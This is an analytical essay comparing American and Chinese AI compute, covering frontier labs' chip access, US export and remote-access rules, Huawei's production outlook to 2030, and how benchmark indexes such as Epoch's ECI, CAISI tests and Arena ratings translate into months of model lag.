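A country's compute is spread over many companies and purposes, and any one lab can use only a fraction of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute was available to the five American developers with the most at the end of 2025. It describes these estimates as more tentative than Epoch's usual data.

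| Developer | H100-equivalents its company owned | H100-equivalents it could use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Few; it rents nearly all | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Few; it rents nearly all | 1 million or more |
| xAI | Most of what it uses | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | About 5 million | Perhaps just under 2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 2.3 million | Perhaps half of Meta's total |

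The two columns would rank the companies very differently. Google owns far more computing power than the others and OpenAI owns very little, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close in use for Epoch to tell which had more. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. Google and Meta also need many chips for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see.

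Companies can also rent computing power that others own. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A tally by owner would still count those chips as xAI's.

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips using the power needs of Nvidia's hardware, then checked the result against the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100, $16 billion would pay for about 910,000 of them for the full year, a plausible average for a company that grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million in that time. The same method would work for Chinese companies' foreign rentals if the companies published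 what they spend on them.

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent, and only part of that went into models for release. If final training runs took about a twentieth of its compute, as its 2024 spending suggests, they would have used the equivalent of about 85,000 of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents running all year. OpenAI could use far more of its chips for one run lasting a few months, but it would then have fewer for experiments and customers.

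China's compute is also divided. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Huawei chips were split among many developers and tended to have many defects, both of which make very large training runs harder.

Whether China's leading labs are further behind than the country as a whole depends on the labs compared. Parrack puts the US-to-China compute ratio for leading labs at about 3.5 to 1, far below the national 9 to 1. If that is right, the leading Chinese lab has a much larger share of its country's compute than the leading American lab has of its own. Pilz and Khan's average of 10 to 1 doesn't suggest such concentration, because it is no lower than their national ratio for compute access.

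The two estimates may both be right. For example, five American labs might have 10 units of compute each, while one Chinese lab has 3 units and four others have half a unit each. The Chinese labs would then average 1 unit, so the average American lab would have 10 times as much compute. But the best-equipped American lab would have only 3.3 times as much as the best-equipped Chinese one.

Comparing the largest labs is more useful for judging whether China can produce one frontier model, while the average is more useful for judging how many strong developers it can support. Choosing a famous lab instead of the best-equipped one can distort the result in the other direction. AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of the world's compute at barely 1 percent when it put the American leader's at 10 to 15 percent.

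The first objection Parrack considers is that China could narrow the gap between the top labs by pooling its chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its compute into one national project. The scenario starts from a Chinese share of 15 percent of the world's compute, so the project gets 10 percent, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company, which is then only 1.5 to 2 times ahead. Whether pooling would work depends heavily on China's actual share. If it is 10 percent, the same policy leaves the American company 2.3 to 3 times ahead, and if it is 5 percent, 4.5 to 6 times.

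Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Epoch's figures are consistent with this. OpenAI has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while China has 1.2 million without smuggled chips and about 1.9 million with them. If China pooled all its compute in one developer, that developer would roughly match OpenAI, but no chips would be left for other Chinese developers or for serving users.

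A country's total computing power is more relevant than any lab's share to the use of AI across its economy. Parrack gives an example in which the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China puts half of its compute into research and an American lab matches that amount, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

### Who controls American chips abroad

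An American company that owns chips in Malaysia can refuse a customer or end a contract, and the US government can put pressure on the company. But American export controls apply to the chip itself, so the government's legal power over it does not depend on who owns it. The controls can require a license to ship a chip from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country. Since American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centers, as Bresnick notes, the controls cover far more chips than American companies own.

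For several years, however, the controls treated buying and renting chips differently. In guidance issued on May 31, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country. A Chinese company could not have a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips without a license, but it could rent them from someone else's Malaysian data center.

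The rules for buying chips could also be stricter for Chinese companies outside China than inside it. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), US officials review applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case if the applications meet certain conditions. Officials still start from a presumption of refusal when the buyer is a Chinese-headquartered company in another country.

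The remote access rule that BIS (2026) announced in November extended the license requirement to chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, shows how American law now considers location, ownership and use together. Malaysia is one of five countries to which exports of advanced chips now need a license because of the risk of diversion. An exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States could cover the owner of the imaginary site, but the owner still needs a license if it knows that the chips will serve a Chinese tenant on a large scale.

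The requirement also applies if a data center takes on a Chinese tenant later, and it binds whoever holds the chips then, even if they had no part in the original sale.

Enforcing these powers abroad is harder. American officials cannot enter a Malaysian building or switch off its servers without help from the Malaysian government or the operator. The May guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop existing activities. Under the November rule, data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, and those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster calls the government's position on the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

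## Projecting the compute gap to 2030

A projection of a country's compute is a running total. An analyst starts with the chips already installed and works forward one year at a time:

installed compute next year = installed compute this year + chips made at home + legal imports + smuggled chips − chips retired

A country's compute access is its installed compute plus what its companies rent abroad. Electricity and buildings limit how many chips can run.

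The United States gets nearly all its AI chips through legal imports, mostly from Taiwan, and American buyers can import as many as they can get. Recent growth is therefore a reasonable first guess at future growth. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. China's computing power is harder to project because it depends on every term in the sum, and American policy affects all of them.

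### Chip production

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s, and that Huawei will make about 1.5 million, equal to 880,000 H100s. Huawei's computing power would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate. Other American companies also supply chips. Shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice the computing power Huawei is estimated to produce all year.

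Huawei is making nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, but their combined computing power has risen by only about two-thirds. The new Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, while the older 910C counted as 0.8 of one. Huawei built the 950 from smaller pieces of silicon, probably because large ones are more likely to contain a defect. Export controls prevent SMIC, which manufactures the chip, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

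The tightest limit now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The other 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies either smuggled in or stockpiled before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

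If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, it would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. This is the source of the widely repeated forecast that Huawei's share will fall from almost 4 percent to about 1 percent. The two figures count different things, however. The one for 2026 includes chips with foreign or slower memory, and the one for 2028 leaves them out. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's share doubles from about 0.5 percent to 1 percent. Epoch AI breaks down the gap on this basis into two factors:

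| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, counting only Chinese-made HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the product of the two) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In this forecast, China's memory shortage eases quickly, but Nvidia's chips improve so much faster than Huawei's that most of the benefit disappears. Huawei does somewhat better when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users, and reaches 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

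Under more generous assumptions, Huawei would make more computing power but still far less than Nvidia. If in 2028 it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, a trade worth over $40 billion, it would make about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI also considers a scenario in which Chinese memory production expands very rapidly by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

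Production forecasts for Huawei have been wrong before. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that favors export controls, tested what it considered a very aggressive assumption of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But the article's conclusion holds up, because even on its aggressive figures, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

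Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but data traveling between distant chips has to share parts of the network and can be delayed. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chips are therefore probably slower in practice than their rated speed.

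Huawei presented a faster version of its roadmap in September, but Somala and Bye still think the company is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Huawei's most ambitious idea, stacking processor layers, should reach its AI chips in 2030. Nvidia plans something similar in 2028.

### Imports and smuggling

For years, China got more computing power from abroad than from its own factories. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier analysis that China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, while Huawei produced 200,000 chips.

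Legal imports now depend on both Washington and Beijing. In January 2026, Washington made H200 sales to China possible, with conditions. Under the Federal Register text, a seller may ship no more than half as many H200s to China as to customers in the United States, and must show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from American orders. But shipments stalled in the spring while Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips, Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. A single decision in Beijing could therefore change China's 2026 total more than any plausible error in the estimate of Huawei's production.

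The next term is smuggling, which the Commerce Department may have reduced on November 23, 2026, when it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. One of them, Megaspeed of Singapore, had imported far more chips than its data centers held. Suppliers need a license to sell controlled goods to a listed company. The listing cuts off future shipments through those seven companies, but it doesn't affect chips already in China, and other companies can take over the trade.

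The effect on nearby suppliers may be larger. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Servers going from Malaysia and Indonesia to China had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers, and Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. But they believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, which a halt in Southeast Asia would not affect.

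### Rented access

Until the remote access rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could make up for some of this gap by renting computing power over a network. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export. The rule keeps that position but narrows it.

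A data center needs a license once it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A developer with that many would need around 14 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations mentioned earlier. An operator cannot get around the limit by splitting a large customer's work among several sites, because data centers that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster.

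If the Commerce Department enforces the rule and grants few licenses, most of the compute China rents abroad could disappear from projections for 2027. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from China.

The same rule affects Chinese chip production by giving foreign chip factories fewer ways to accept advanced designs from companies the US government has not approved. Huawei previously bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, and tighter checks would make that harder to repeat.

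### Power and construction

China has an advantage in electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a layer-by-layer technology comparison for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as the leader in energy and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a Chinese power buildout that includes floating wind turbines 70 kilometers offshore. In August, the state-run newspaper China Daily reported that the energy company Envision had finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, in Inner Mongolia.

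Huawei's data center at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows what happens when a country has more electricity than chips to use it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment on each building to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, and by August 2026 three buildings held about 81,000 H100-equivalents and could draw 170 megawatts. That is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about 12 percent of what Colossus 2 has today.

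*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Horinger as one of China's largest AI data centers. The data center has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than half as many as a cluster of Nvidia's B200s. China therefore needs some of its extra electricity just to make up for less efficient chips.

China can easily supply enough power for its AI chips. At Horinger's efficiency, the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's most generous case for 2030 would need 25 to 38 gigawatts. China has added an average of more than 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year since 2020, so the chips would use about a tenth of one year's additions.

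Power is a tighter constraint for the United States than for China. If three-quarters of Nvidia's 2028 output went to the United States and was no more efficient than the B200, those chips would need around 70 gigawatts, or about two years of recent American additions to generating capacity. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the B200's generation. If that applies to 8-bit calculation, the requirement falls to about 14 gigawatts, still more than a third of a year's additions. These figures are rough, since wind and solar plants run at full capacity only part of the time, but they show why power could slow the American buildout well before it slows the Chinese one. China would benefit far more from its power advantage if it could also get the chips.

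### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, combines these terms into two scenarios. In the first, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US hyperscalers. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licenses. Each scenario has two versions, one in which China's own chip production is weak and one in which it is strong.

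| Ratio of US to Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The ratio compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. A chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents therefore counts toward both totals.

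Foreign supply accounts for the difference in 2027, because Chinese factories cannot expand much by then. By 2030, domestic production matters about as much. If American compute is set at 100 in every case, China has about 6 with strict enforcement and weak production. Either strong production or the transactional policy alone raises that to 20, and the two together raise it to about 33, so each adds roughly 14. Strong production seems far more powerful under strict enforcement only because China starts from so little that the same addition cuts the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 17 to 5.

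The strong version is probably too optimistic. Under strict enforcement, it would give China a fifth as much compute as the United States, mostly from its own factories. Even in Epoch AI's most generous case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's in 2028, and its output in earlier years would be much lower. Other Chinese designers would add to this, though Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80 percent.

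Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely. Fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House would keep the United States from committing fully to either policy.

### Whether controls preserve the lead

Supporters of export controls argue that the United States should use its advantage in compute while it lasts. CNAS (2025) predicted that the gap in capability would widen as the controls took hold. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly says that Nvidia's best chips are now five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The 17-fold figure compares single chips and is unrelated to the 17 in Rhodium's scenarios.

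The best evidence for their side is that Huawei's two main problems, memory and transistor density, trace to equipment or parts that the controls restrict. Chinese developers also still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

Opponents reply that the controls give China a reason to build its own industry. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would profit from more exports, argues that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Market figures offer some support for the opponents' view. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a forecast by the broker Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall to about 8 percent in the coming years, from 66 percent in 2024. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent in 2026. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale,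 2026) covers a report that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions.

However, a larger share of the Chinese market is weak evidence that China is catching up. Huawei can replace Nvidia at home while China as a whole falls further behind, and 60 percent growth is slow when the world's new computing power grows by 150 percent a year. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* reports that Bernstein has also forecast that Chinese chip supply could exceed domestic demand by 2028. So far, demand has exceeded supply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad because it could not make enough for Chinese customers.

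Opponents of the controls have a better argument about software. The controls push Chinese labs to use Ascend chips, and demanding users find the faults that Huawei needs to fix. Better software would attract more users. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest, but finds that the process has barely begun.

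Both sides' arguments depend on what China would do without the controls. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held back many of the chips, which suggests that it would pursue self-reliance even if American chips were freely available. That counts against Huang's argument, though Beijing might have been less determined if the United States had never imposed controls.

If strict enforcement leads to strong Chinese production and a transactional policy leads to weak production, Rhodium's figures give a ratio of 5 in 2030 either way. Strict enforcement would then leave the United States with no larger a lead in 2030 than a transactional policy would, but it would still have given the country a larger lead in 2027. People who expect AI to start building its own successors within a year or two therefore have good reason to prefer strict controls, even if they accept the argument about self-reliance.

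The evidence favors the view that export controls reduce China's compute through 2030, but what happens afterwards is much less clear. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without investment in domestic innovation. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines and the United States may be short of electricity.

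### Converting a ratio into years

A compute ratio is easier to interpret as a delay. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's compute multiplies by g every year. Going back one year divides the leader's compute by g, and going back t years divides it by g multiplied by itself t times. The leader had what the follower has now when that divisor equaled R:

gᵗ = R, so t = ln R ÷ ln g

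Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold gap and 2.5-fold yearly growth, t = 2.30 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.5 years. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the same gap is 1.9 years, because the leader passed the follower's level more recently.

| Compute ratio | Years behind at 2.5-fold growth | Years behind at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
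| 12 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 17 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

The delay in years varies much less than the compute ratio. When American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling the ratio adds only about nine months, so even a large error in counting China's chips changes the delay modestly. The growth rate matters more. If American growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap would equal a delay of 5.7 years.

The formula assumes that the leader's compute grew at a steady rate over the whole period, and that R and g refer to the same kind of compute. It measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present compute, so it can't predict when the follower will catch up. Calculating how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level requires using the follower's growth rate for g. If China's compute only doubled each year, closing a tenfold gap to today's American level would take 3.3 years.

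Catching up with a leader that keeps growing takes longer still, because g becomes the follower's annual growth factor divided by the leader's. If China's compute grew 3.3-fold a year and America's 2.5-fold, China would need more than eight years to close a tenfold gap.

The projected delay applies only to compute. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years, partly because developers can learn from a competitor's models without matching its chips.

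## Measuring how many months one country's models trail another's

If Chinese models trail American ones by six months, the best Chinese model now is about as good as the best American model was six months ago. Checking such a claim requires a single measure of how good a model is. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, don't provide one by themselves because each covers only some kinds of task, few models have been tested on all of them, and strong models get nearly everything right on the easier ones.

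### Putting different tests on one scale

Epoch AI combines benchmark results in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index borrows from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

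Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50 percent, and one with 155 scores 73 percent. Models at 165 and 170 score 95 and 98 percent. The models in each pair are 5 points apart in capability, but the difference in their scores shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3 because the stronger pair solves almost every problem. A shrinking difference in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that one model is catching up with another.

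Epoch AI starts with only the benchmark scores and uses a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing them. This works even if many models haven't been tested on many of the benchmarks, as long as the results overlap enough. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets the capability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

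The fitting removes the need to choose weights by hand, but someone still has to select the benchmarks. A single number also doesn't show a model's strengths and weaknesses.

### Backward and forward gaps

There are two ways to turn a difference in scores into months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability.

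The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 12 points a year, while the follower gains 8. The leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower needs nine months to reach the leader's current level, so the forward-looking gap is nine months, and by then the leader will be 9 points ahead. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking because calculating them requires no forecast.

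The backward-looking gap is hard to measure because labs release models weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. An analyst can find the American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese model, whose release dates give a lower and an upper limit for the lag. Or the analyst can fit one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, then measure how many months apart the lines are. Trend lines are less affected by any single release, but they are slow to reflect a real change of pace.

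### Kimi K3 as an example

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open-weight model. Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks showed K3 beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three models were less than two months old. A few days later, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, said the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

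*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), gives the most detailed calculation of K3's lag. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 computed a provisional score of 155.5 from about ten benchmarks, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

That score put K3 just above GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released 5.3 months earlier, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months old. American models had passed K3's level between those two releases, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

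The bracket between neighboring models is less precise than it looks, because scores on the index change a little as new results come in. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, GPT-5.3-Codex has 155.9, which would put K3 just below it. Until OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the American record was 154.2, set by GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, so a change of less than half a point would move the bracket to 5.3 to 7.1 months.

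The uncertainty in K3's own score has a larger effect. Its confidence interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, scores that American models on the same list first reached in December 2025 and late April 2026. A true score within that range would mean a lag of 2.8 to 7.1 months.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on April 7. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, and scaling01 converted this to about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch. The 90 percent band around the trend runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months, not counting the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score. Measured from K3's release instead of from April, the wait is a little under eight months.

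The individual trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai both reach 161 earlier, in late December 2026, which would make the gap less than nine months. But these are the fastest-improving Chinese labs, and labs picked for rapid recent improvement often slow down afterwards.

Mythos Preview does not affect K3's backward-looking gap, because K3 is not close to Mythos Preview's level. A big jump by the leader affects only the forward-looking gap at first, and shows up in the backward-looking gap once the follower reaches the new level.

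### Why another index gives six weeks

K3 is only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It scores between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and scaling01 interpolates between the two to get a lag of 1.5 months. The trend lines on this index give a lag of 2.9 months.

The two indexes emphasize different skills. Short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out several steps by itself, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The firm sets the weights by hand, without adjusting for how hard each benchmark is. K3 is very good at coding and agent tasks but much weaker at FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Epoch AI's early results put it behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. K3's provisional ECI score is based partly on FrontierMath.

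The two indexes usually agree closely, so scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict its ECI score. The prediction was 158.3, nearly 3 points higher than the score computed directly. K3 is therefore better at what Artificial Analysis tests than its general capability would suggest. If K3 had scored 158.3 on the ECI, its lag would have been under three months instead of about five.

The indexes also lead to opposite forecasts, with the Chinese trend line overtaking the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Neither forecast deserves much confidence, because each extends a short history of uneven releases. The ECI is the better guide to general capability, while the Artificial Analysis index better reflects the differences a business would notice when choosing a model for everyday programming.

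### Averages and government tests

Epoch AI finds that American labs developed every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 on. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. K3's lag of five or six months would therefore be slightly shorter than average.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, and finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly compares China with the United States, though it leaves out China's closed models. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

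OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, but 8 points can still equal a lag of four months because the frontier moved unevenly. The top score barely changed between August and mid-November 2025, then rose by about 9 points in just over five months. When the leader improves faster, the same difference in capability equals fewer months. The difference in capability can therefore grow while the lag stays at four months.

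The US government's estimates are less favorable to China. They come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department, the same department that runs export controls. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI's method is a simpler relative of the ECI. It works with individual problems instead of whole benchmarks, and it uses no slopes:

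chance of solving a problem = σ(capability − difficulty)

CAISI gives equal weight to five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scales the scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

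V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, where it was roughly level with American models that were two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, put the model about three to six months behind the frontier.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and says that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady one. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to get a particular result. But its weighting still affects the result, because hacking counts for a fifth of the total and is one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. That weighting makes sense for a government worried about cyberattacks, but not for a company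 that wants help with science or mathematics.

CAISI's next estimate was lower, at six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it matched a model from February. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have made it less than two months behind.

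| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report | about 2 |
| | DeepSeek's own judgment | 3 to 6 |
| | CAISI, five areas | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Z.ai's claim about coding | under 2 |
| | CAISI, hacking only | about 4 |
| | CAISI, overall | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index, neighboring models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
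| | ECI, neighboring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| | ECI, trend lines | about 6 |

For each of these models, the measured lag varies at least threefold depending on the tests used. On the broad measures that no Chinese or American lab controls, the lag is four to eight months.

### Gaps in percent

The best-known figure is probably Stanford's. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers side by side and choose the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was rated 1,464.

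Arena's ratings work like the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two ratings, d, gives the chance that the higher-rated model wins a comparison:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 39 points, the American model should win about 56 percent of comparisons. This lead is small, but the percentage Stanford calculated from it means very little, because the zero point is arbitrary and only the difference between two ratings affects the predictions. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, Stanford's figure would fall to 1.6 percent, and if Arena subtracted 1,000, the figure would rise to 8.4 percent. Either change would leave the predicted win rate at about 56 percent.

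The Next Web contrasts the 2.7 percent gap with one of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the earlier range comes from scores on several benchmarks. The two figures are in different units, so their difference does not measure how far China has caught up. Arena records which answer people prefer, and two models can please users almost equally on everyday questions yet differ greatly on problems that take hours of work.

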